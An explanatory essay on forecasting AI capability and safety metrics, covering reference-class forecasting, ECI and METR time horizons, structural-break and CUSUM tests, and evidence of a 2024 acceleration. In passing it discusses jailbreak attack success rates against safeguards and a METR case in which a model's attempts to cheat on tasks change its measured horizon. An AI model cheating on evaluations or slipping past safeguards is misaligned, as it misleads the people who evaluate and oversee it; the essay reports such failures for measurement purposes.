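# When earlier AI models stop being a guide to the next one

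## What does it mean to predict a new AI model from earlier ones?

AI developers release new models every few months, and people base much of what they expect from the next one on measurements of earlier ones, such as how fast test scores rose, how often safeguards failed, and how often a model misbehaved. For example, a developer might send its current model 1,000 harmful requests, each disguised to slip past the safeguards, and find that the model complies with 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. The safety team might then tentatively forecast 2% for the successor due in three months.

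The team is assuming that whatever produced the 2% (the training, the safeguards, the attackers' tricks, the way graders judge an answer) will work on the new model as it did on the old. Sampling error is only a small part of what could go wrong. With 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, the usual 95% interval for the old model's rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and 100,000 requests would make it much narrower. But those requests would measure only the old model's rate. They wouldn't show how much rates vary between models, because the sample size for that is the number of models tested, which here is one.

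### The outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the classic argument for starting a forecast from the base rate. They separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the first kind of knowledge covers the author, style and plot, and the second covers how novels generally sell. They argued that people rely on the first kind even when they have little of it, and predict better when they treat the problem as one of many and ask how such cases usually turn out. Forecasters now call this approach the outside view, and predicting from the details of the case the inside view.

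*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years. Flyvbjerg's version of the method is to choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

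A forecast can still use what is known about the new case. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a forecast between the class average and the forecaster's hunch, and closer to the average if such hunches have been less reliable. If r is the correlation between past hunches and past results, and the two vary about equally, the corrected forecast is the average plus r times the difference between the hunch and the average. Suppose a developer's earlier models failed 4% of the time on average, the team expects a new safeguard to lower that to 1%, and r is 0.5. The forecast is then 4 − 0.5 × 3, or 2.5%.

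The method has weaknesses that matter for AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions about the method's validity and limits remain open even for large construction projects. Planners of those projects have decades of finished cases to draw on, while AI forecasters have only a handful of model generations.

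### Which class?

Every case belongs to many classes, and the probability assigned to it can depend on which class is used. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated this with an imagined consumptive Englishman. If a stay in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten and helps nine consumptives in ten, whether he should go depends on which class he is placed in. Hans Reichenbach, who named this the problem of the reference class, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice is of limited help here, because "Englishmen" and "consumptives" are both well documented and neither contains the other, while the class of consumptive Englishmen may have no statistics at all. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem arises under all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define it as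 a frequency. Hájek's solution is to treat probabilities as conditional from the start, such as a 2% chance given one class and perhaps 6% given another.

The safety team is in the same position. Its own last few models might average 2%, models trained by the same method 6%, and models of similar size 11%, and the new model belongs to all three groups.

A forecast can change considerably depending on which earlier models it is based on. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. A forecast from the Opus line alone would have added the average step since Opus 4 to Opus 4.8's score of 157.7, giving 160.7. A forecast from record-setting models would have added six weeks of growth at the frontier's 14 points a year to the record of 162.5,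 giving 164.2. A forecast from the ten models that Epoch AI lists for that July before Opus 5 would have been their average, 154.0. Opus 5 scored 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The July average was therefore a poor forecast, but the other two forecasts both fall within the interval, so the result doesn't show which of those two groups of models was the better guide.

Kahneman and Tversky noted this trade-off in their publishing example. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison for a new book, but its sales may well fall outside the range of that author's earlier sales. A large, mixed class gives a good estimate of an average, but that average may have little to do with the case being predicted.

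### Same level or same growth

The 2% forecast would be legitimate under a statistical condition called exchangeability. A forecaster treats cases as exchangeable if shuffling their order would change none of the probabilities. For example, when marbles are drawn from a bag of unknown colours, each draw gives some information about the bag, and the order of the draws doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician behind the idea, proved that an endless exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution, which is why past frequencies are a guide to the next draw.

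If learning only that a model is the newest would change your guess about its failure rate, you do not regard the models as exchangeable. Hardly anyone regards them as exchangeable on capability scores, since newer models score higher.

A trend forecast assumes only that the rule of growth stays the same, so that the steps from one model to the next are exchangeable even though the scores are not. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a similar approach for development projects, because percentage cost overruns are easier to compare across technologies than the costs themselves.

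Extrapolating the trend with "the same growth rule" is still ambiguous. Suppose models have gained 3 points each time and the latest scored 8 points above the trend line. If the steps are exchangeable, the next model should score roughly 3 points higher than the latest. If the deviations from a fixed line are exchangeable, the next model should fall back to the line, about 8 points below the first forecast.

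A rule for predicting new models from earlier ones needs a reason to keep holding. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extrapolated frontier capability in a straight line, but cautioned that this ignores what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could flatten the line, and AI systems that speed up AI research could steepen it.

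### What the measures measure

ECI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of who scored what, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point has no fixed meaning outside this equation. It adds α to the log-odds of the expected score, and α differs between benchmarks. Going from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. When ECI launched, Epoch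 AI equated 5 points very roughly with one doubling of the time horizon, the next measure. Ho and colleagues say openly that no single number can capture everything a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human, however long the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of length. The horizon is where that curve crosses 50%. Because the scale is logarithmic, it is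 natural to measure changes in the horizon in doublings. A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

Time horizons also show why the difference between a level and a growth rule matters. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

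The attack success rate is the simplest of the three to compute. It is the number of attempts that get a model to break its safety rules divided by the total number of attempts, so an increase of one percentage point means one more success per hundred attempts. The rate depends on the list of forbidden requests, the attack method, the judge who decides what counts as a success and the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker allowed 50 attempts would get through 64% of the time, so the same model could be reported as having a rate of 2% or 64%.

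### Five patterns that look alike

Suppose four models in a row scored 100, 103, 106 and 109, so the rule is that each model scores 3 points more than the last. The next four might score as follows.

| What happened | Model 5 | Model 6 | Model 7 | Model 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, measured perfectly | 112 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Noise | 113 | 114 | 119 | 120 |
| Outlier | 120 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
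| Level shift | 120 | 123 | 126 | 129 |
| Slope change, to 6 per model | 115 | 121 | 127 | 133 |
| New version of the test, 8 points more generous | 120 | 123 | 126 | 129 |

Noise is scatter around a trend that hasn't changed. An outlier is a single score far from the trend, and later models return to the trend. In a level shift, scores move to a new level and then grow at the old rate. A slope change alters the growth rate. The last row covers a case in which the models themselves did not change.

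At model 5, three of these scenarios give the same score of 120. The slope change gives a score only 3 points higher than expected, which could be noise, since the 90% intervals on recent frontier ECI scores extend about 3 points either way. The outlier can be identified at model 6. The level shift and the slope change differ by a single point at model 7 and become clearly distinguishable only at model 8. Formal break tests also require these later observations. Meanwhile, the forecasts for model 9 range from 124 to 139.

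Real scores fluctuate around a trend in this way. OpenAI's o1 came out three months after o1-mini and scored 6.0 points higher on ECI, which looks like a jump. The next model to set a record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out three and a half months later and scored 2.0 points higher than o1. Over the whole period, scores rose by close to 15 points a year, in line with the 14 that Epoch AI reports for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The corresponding figure for non-reasoning models is 6, so if the whole field had moved from non-reasoning to reasoning models, the trend would have shown a change in slope.

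The last row of the table is identical to the level shift, and waiting won't help to tell them apart. Someone has to run the old models on the new test. METR (2026) did this in January 2026, when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and switched to different testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and an early GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old error margins, but because recent models moved up and older ones moved down, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 4.6 at the old rate and 6.9 at the new one.

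Changing the scoring rules can distort comparisons between models more than changing the tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Even an unchanged test can mislead if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would look unusually fast between 3 and 30 minutes.

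METR changed its task suite again in November 2026, using far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rerunning old models gets harder with every such change. In January METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

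## How do statistical tests find a break in a short series?

A break test compares how well two descriptions fit the same scores, one with a single rule throughout and one with a rule that changes at some date. The second always fits at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so the analyst has to determine whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce. The test doesn't check how the scores were obtained, so a change in the benchmark can also show up as a break.

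### One line or two

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. Suppose eight successive models score 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8, 12.1, 15.9, 20.2 and 23.8, and an analyst suspects that growth changed after the fourth, when the developer adopted a new training method.

The analyst first fits one straight line to all eight scores by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared misses. It rises by 3.18 points per model, and the squared misses add up to 10.90. Call this RSS1, for residual sum of squares. The misses follow a pattern: the first score is 1.7 points above the line, the fourth is 2.1 below it and the last is 1.2 above it. The analyst then fits one line to the first four scores and another to the last four. These rise by 1.94 and 3.94 points per model, and their squared misses add up to only 0.164, which is RSS2. The Chow statistic is

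F = ((RSS1 − RSS2)/k) / (RSS2/(n − 2k))

where n is the number of scores (8) and k is the number of coefficients in a line (2, a starting level and a slope). The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, 10.73/2 or about 5.37. The denominator estimates the remaining noise. Eight scores minus four fitted coefficients leaves four, and 0.164/4 is 0.041. F is therefore about 131. Without a break, the numerator and denominator would both estimate the same noise, F would typically be around 1, and it would exceed 6.94 only 5% of the time.

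The scores in this series lie only about 0.14 points from their lines, and real series are far noisier. If every distance were five times larger, around 0.7 points, F would fall to 5.2, which isn't significant, even though the growth rate would still double.

A large F also doesn't show whether the two lines differ in level, in slope or in both. The analyst has to look at the lines to find out.

### Searching for the date

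The analyst usually doesn't know the date of a break in advance, so they try every possible date and keep the largest F, called sup-F. If each segment must contain at least three scores, the example has three candidate dates. F is 124 for a break after the third model, 131 after the fourth and 8.0 after the fifth. The first two values are close because the fourth model's score of 7.8 lies near both lines and could belong to either. The analyst can therefore be sure that there was a break but unsure which model it came after.

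The critical value of 6.94 no longer applies after a search, because it gives a 5% false-alarm rate only for a single date. With ten independent dates, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, traced the problem to the break date, a parameter that has no meaning under the hypothesis of no break. The usual theory doesn't cover that case. Andrews worked out how the largest statistic behaves in long series without a break and published tables of critical values.

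Andrews's tables are less reliable for short series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched for a break in about 200 quarters of US economic growth, using a model with seven coefficients and a statistic closely related to F but on a larger scale. The largest value was 27, compared with a 1% critical value of 18.5 for a date fixed in advance and 26.7 for a search. The break therefore looked highly significant even by Andrews's tables, with p = 0.008.

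Hansen then replaced the tables with a simulation called a bootstrap. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series that have no break but have noise like that in the real data, and runs the whole search on each one. The p-value is the share of these series whose largest statistic is at least as big as the real one. This accounts for the chance of finding a large statistic just by searching many dates. For US growth the bootstrap p-value was 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant. Hansen concluded that the search test finds far too many breaks in small samples. A series of frontier AI models may have fewer than 20 observations, so a bootstrap is almost essential.

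According to the manual for Stata, a statistics package, tests that use the average F over all dates have much more power than tests that use the largest F, meaning they have a better chance of detecting a real break. They are optimal when the change is small.

### Several breaks, or a curve

A long series may contain more than one break, and trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an efficient way to find the combination with the smallest total squared error. The computer first fits a line to every possible stretch of consecutive scores and records its squared error. It then uses the best divisions of shorter stretches to find the best divisions of longer ones. For example, the best division of the first 15 scores into three segments must be the best division of some smaller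 number of opening scores into two, plus one more segment, so the computer only has to try different positions for the last break. The number of fits grows with the square of the series length, however many breaks there are.

The analyst still has to decide how many breaks to accept. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes three kinds of test from Bai and Perron, which compare no breaks with a fixed number, no breaks with any number up to a limit, and a given number with one more. With the last kind, an analyst can add breaks one at a time until the next is no longer significant. Short series limit how many breaks can be tested this way. The software toolkit in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) requires at least 10 observations for its Bai-Perron test and 20 for its Chow test.

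Another way to choose the number of segments is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a penalty for every extra parameter:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

Here p is the number of coefficients plus break dates, and we choose the description with the lowest BIC. In the eight-score example, one line has p = 2 and a BIC of 6.6, while two lines have p = 5 and a BIC of −20.7. In the noisier version, with misses five times larger, one line has a BIC of 9.1 and two lines have 5.0. BIC still favours a break that was not significant in the Chow test, because the penalty per parameter, ln n, is small when n is small. On eight points of pure noise, two lines would have the lower BIC about 21% of the time even if the analyst tried only one date. BIC results for short series therefore also need checking against simulated data.

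A test can correctly reject a straight line even when the trend has no break. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proved that if a trend speeds up continuously, a break test on a long enough series will reject the single line and give a break date, although nothing happened on that date. Vera-Valdés tested for curvature instead, by adding a term such as t² or t·log t to the line and checking whether its coefficient was above zero. This avoids giving a false date, but it can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual, because the two look nearly the same in any series of realistic length. The difference matters for forecasting because the growth rate stays at its new level after a one-time slope change but keeps rising on a curve.

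### A break in experimental judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied the Chow search to a benchmark of experimental judgement. The AI model under test designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one processor. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the processor time the model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half as much.

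The trend is based on 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the logarithm of the multiplier against release date, which makes a constant doubling time a straight line. A single line missed in the same way as in the eight-score example, with points above it at both ends and below it in the middle. They then tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They made 3,000 artificial series by adding resampled misses to the single line, and fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

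The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn redrew the tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and repeated the search each time. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of these draws, at GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and at Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the others. A gradual acceleration could easily produce this spread of dates. Allowing for the uncertain date, the 95% interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months for the new doubling time and 6.6 to 54 months for the old one. The interval for the old one is wide, as expected with only six of the 17 models released before GPT-5.2.

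Several checks support the change in slope. GPT-5.2 scored 0.28 and Opus 4.5, the previous frontier model, scored 0.12, so part of the improvement in fit could have come from a one-off jump. But when Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a connected line that bends at the break, with no jump allowed, the new doubling time was 2.5 months. Leaving out the two newest models weakened the break most, but it was still significant in 82% of draws. The break also appeared when they replaced the release date with the ECI score, which measures general capability. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after it (sup-F 14.5, p = 0.003), which faster general progress would not produce by itself.

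Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of each model's final result in the same runs, regardless of how quickly it got there, but this measure showed no statistically significant break. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Its largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.12. An ordinary F table, which assumes that the analyst chose the date beforehand, would have given a p-value of about 0.008 for the same F. Someone who noticed the bend on the graph and ran a plain Chow test there would therefore have reported a second break.

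So the models' efficiency began improving faster, but it is unclear whether the quality of their final results did too. A forecaster who wants to know whether "experimental judgement" has broken from its trend has to say whether the forecast is about efficiency or the quality of results.

### Counting failures as they happen

All the tests so far apply to a finished series, but safety teams often want an alarm while results are still coming in. For example, a team may want to know quickly if a safeguard that normally fails in 1% of trials starts failing in 3%. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for such problems called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

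The team keeps a running total. A failure is three times as likely at a 3% failure rate as at a 1% rate, so each failure adds ln 3, or about 1.10. A success is slightly less likely at the higher rate (97% against 99%), so each success subtracts ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02. The total can't go below zero, because a long run of successes would otherwise push it so low that a later rise in failures could go unnoticed. When the total reaches a threshold, say 4, the test raises an alarm.

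If the rate is 3%, the total grows on average by 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.013 per trial. It therefore takes roughly 300 trials to reach 4, during which the safeguard fails about nine times. A cluster of failures sets off the alarm sooner. For example, five within 78 trials are enough. If the rate is still 1%, the total tends to fall back to zero, and a false alarm occurs about once in 7,000 trials. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 would make false alarms about seven times rarer and add about 150 trials to the delay in detecting a 3% rate.

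This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If testers send 50 variants of the same trick, failures will cluster and false alarms will be more common. The team also has to know the normal failure rate. But trials take much less time and effort than new models. If the team carries the same total over to a new model, it can detect a tripled failure rate within an afternoon of testing, while an analyst of capability trends has to wait for more releases.

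Researchers also use CUSUM to date changes in finished series, but the date can depend heavily on which method they choose. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) tracked when a small language model began to prefer grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones during 30,800 steps of training. For nine kinds of grammatical contrast that the model got right only late in training, CUSUM put the change at step 20,367 on average, while another change-point method put it at step 6,994.

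*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) shows a problem with the significance test. The paper measures how much of the variation in four benchmarks a single common factor explains, recalculating that share after adding each AI model. A CUSUM test found a break in early 2024 (p = 0.004). But as the paper acknowledges, consecutive values share nearly all their data, and the p-value comes from shuffling the order of the models. Shuffling removes any trend, so a slow, steady drift would also look significant.

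### A running probability of a break

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaced the alarm with a probability that changes after every observation. The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break. At each step, either the run continues and its length grows by one, or a break resets it to zero. The analyst has to supply the chance of a reset, called the hazard. If breaks come every 10 observations on average and are equally likely at every step, the hazard is 1/10.

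When a new score arrives, the computer predicts it once for each possible run length, using only the data from that run. It multiplies the probability of each run length by how likely the actual score was under that prediction, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a new model's score is eight times as likely if a new run has just begun as it is on the old trend. With a hazard of 1/10, the odds of a break are 0.1 × 8 to 0.9 × 1, which is a probability of 47%. A second score with the same ratio raises it to 88%.

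The choice of hazard matters a great deal in a short series. At 1/50, the same two scores would give 14% and then 57%. Adams and MacKay chose their hazards by hand. For 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, for example, they assumed an average of 250 measurements between breaks. The data soon outweigh this choice when there are thousands of measurements. But with a dozen AI models and perhaps one break among them, nobody can estimate how often breaks happen, so two careful analysts could reasonably report very different probabilities.

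The method has an advantage for forecasting because it averages its predictions over all the run lengths that are still plausible. After a likely break, the forecast uses less data, so its range widens. In the drilling data, Adams and MacKay found that the predicted variance rose immediately after each change.

### How long a break goes unnoticed

Break tests are least reliable for the newest observations, which matter most to a forecaster. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the series from the search for a break date, because a line can fit almost any two or three points.

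Andrews later designed a test that checks whether the newest few scores in a series fit the old rule worse than earlier stretches of the same length did. The test needs a fairly long history. With 12 earlier models and two new ones, there are only 11 earlier pairs for comparison. Even if nothing had changed, the new pair would fit worst about one time in 12, so the result couldn't be significant at the 5% level however strange the new scores were.

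A rough calculation shows how long a change in the slope of capability might go unnoticed. Suppose each new model improves on the last by d more than it would have under the old trend. The first model after the break is d above the old line, the second 2d and the third 3d. The evidence grows with the squares of these gaps, so later models count for much more than early ones. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the sum of the squared gaps must reach about 7.8 times the noise variance.

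Suppose ECI was growing by 14 points a year and a new frontier model comes out every two months. The usual ±3-point 90% interval on frontier ECI scores corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The delays would be as follows.

| Change in the growth rate | Noise of 1.8 points | Noise of 3.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4 months | 8 months |
| Rises by a half | 8 months | 12 months |
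| Rises by a quarter | 12 months | 20 months |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows both the exact old trend and the date of the break. An analyst who has to search for the date needs stronger evidence and takes longer to find the break.

Ho and colleagues studied the delay in detecting a break by simulating histories of AI progress, for example with 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, in which the pace of capability growth doubled at the start of 2027. Each model had scores on only a quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from these scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, and checked whether the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it. They could detect the doubling about three months after it began.

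Noise lengthened the delay most. When Ho and colleagues raised it eightfold, from half their baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to what the sum of squares predicts. The sum grows roughly with the cube of the time since the break, so eight times the noise should mean four times the delay. Detection also took 27% less time when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Based on the sum of squares, a quadrupling of the pace should be detected in about half the time of a doubling, but in the simulations it was detected only slightly sooner.

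The procedure detected accelerations quickly but raised many false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the history. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the procedure caught 90% of them, only 37% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, alongside other evidence. A stricter rule would raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real acceleration, as with the CUSUM threshold.

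Rerunning a test after every release creates the same problem as searching over dates, because each run is another chance for a false alarm. Vera-Valdés tested global temperatures for acceleration in 432 overlapping periods, each ending a month later than the last, and used a bootstrap to control the false-alarm rate across all of them. The five main records all track global temperature and contain more than 50 years of monthly data, but they gave different results. With the t·log t term, acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one record, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. It was still not detectable in the other two at the end of 2025.

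A finding of "no significant break" means little without the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real break. Suppose an analyst thinks a break is as likely as not and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test would detect a real break 90% of the time, a negative result raises the probability of no break from 50% to 90%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the same result raises that probability to just 58%. The p-value of 0.12 for TasteVal's final scores is ambiguous in this way because it comes from 17 models and only eight tasks. An analyst can make such a result more useful by simulating breaks of different sizes in the same series and reporting the smallest one the test usually detects.

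## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The best-documented candidate for a structural break in AI capability is a speed-up in 2024. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, a 90% increase in pace. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, a change Epoch AI dated to October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, between those two dates.

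The change was large enough to make a forecast miss by about 12 points. Extending the old rate from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 in April 2024 would have given about 138 for August 2025, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, scored 150.

### From seven months to four

The time horizon's history is harder to interpret because METR changed its test over time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. It also mentioned that the doubling time may have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported this.

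In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that longer tasks would be needed as models improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that on this suite the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161).

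Only part of the commonly cited drop in doubling time, from seven months to four, is faster progress. The original trend is 1.7 doublings a year. A line fitted from 2023 onwards gives 2.2 on the old task suite and 2.8 on the new one, so about half of the apparent speed-up came from new tasks and new testing software. The slow early rate also depends on very few models, as only three of METR's record-setting models came out before 2023: GPT-2, GPT-3 and a version of GPT-3.5.

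Time horizons can support claims about several years of progress, but they are too noisy to date a change to a particular quarter. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error margins for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the second model was obviously more capable. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025.

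### Eight curves and four measures

The most thorough test of the 2024 acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight curves on four measures. The first two were ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to research-level problems, and the fourth from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. For the last two, it used the same kind of S-shaped curve as for ECI.

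In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first score, and the other letters are numbers adjusted to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to add the bend | Can change once |
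| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve can always fit past scores more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process until no models were left, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI tried several forecasting distances but had decided beforehand to use six months as the main one, as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead to be useful and the short history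 available.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. The usual way keeps only models that set a record, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into daily series, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Epoch AI then removed single models, or a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

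On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. All four ways of preparing the data led to the same broad conclusion. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, so the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain. That matters a lot for long forecasts, because the reasoning split implies steady growth from now on, while the hyperbola implies infinite capability within a few years.

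The winning curve relied on hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, when there weren't any. The study is therefore poor evidence that forecasters could have predicted the break, but better evidence that they should have treated reasoning models as a separate reference class as soon as there were a few of them.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line giving the best forecasts. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that developers have not focused their recent training on working under the test's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other is that WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could easily have gone undetected.

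If the first explanation is right, the speed-up is confined to the kinds of work developers train for, and forecasters can still rely on the old single line for unfamiliar tasks. If the second is right, progress on WeirdML may have sped up along with everything else. The validation was weaker here than elsewhere. Its first window ended in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, so every forecast it scored began after the supposed break. Testing more old models would help check the second explanation, and allowing models more attempts and tools would help check the first.

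Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This makes the first explanation more plausible.

### The awkward date

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have begun in September 2024, but the usual estimates put it earlier. The dates below for the bend come from removing a random fifth of METR's record-setting models, fitting a line with one bend to the rest, and repeating this thousands of times.

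| Percentile | Date of the bend |
|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 (start of January 2023) |
| 25th | 2024.14 (late February 2024) |
| 50th | 2024.31 (late April 2024) |
| 75th | 2024.35 (early May 2024) |
| 95th | 2024.36 (mid-May 2024) |

The early end is very uncertain, and the late end is misleadingly precise, to within weeks. Epoch AI's date for the same measure was October 2024, five months after the 95th percentile. Removing models at random shows how much the date depends on individual releases, but every run uses the same tasks and starting year and assumes that growth bent once without a jump.

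Taken at face value, the dates rule out some causes. Training on human feedback, which made chatbots follow instructions, came too early, since OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022. Reasoning models came about four months too late. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers fits better, because developers could have used it before they released models that reason at length. DeepSeek researchers published GRPO, an influential method for this kind of training, in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, was so good at programming that some people suspected Anthropic was already doing something similar. Without details of how developers trained these models, this explanation remains a guess.

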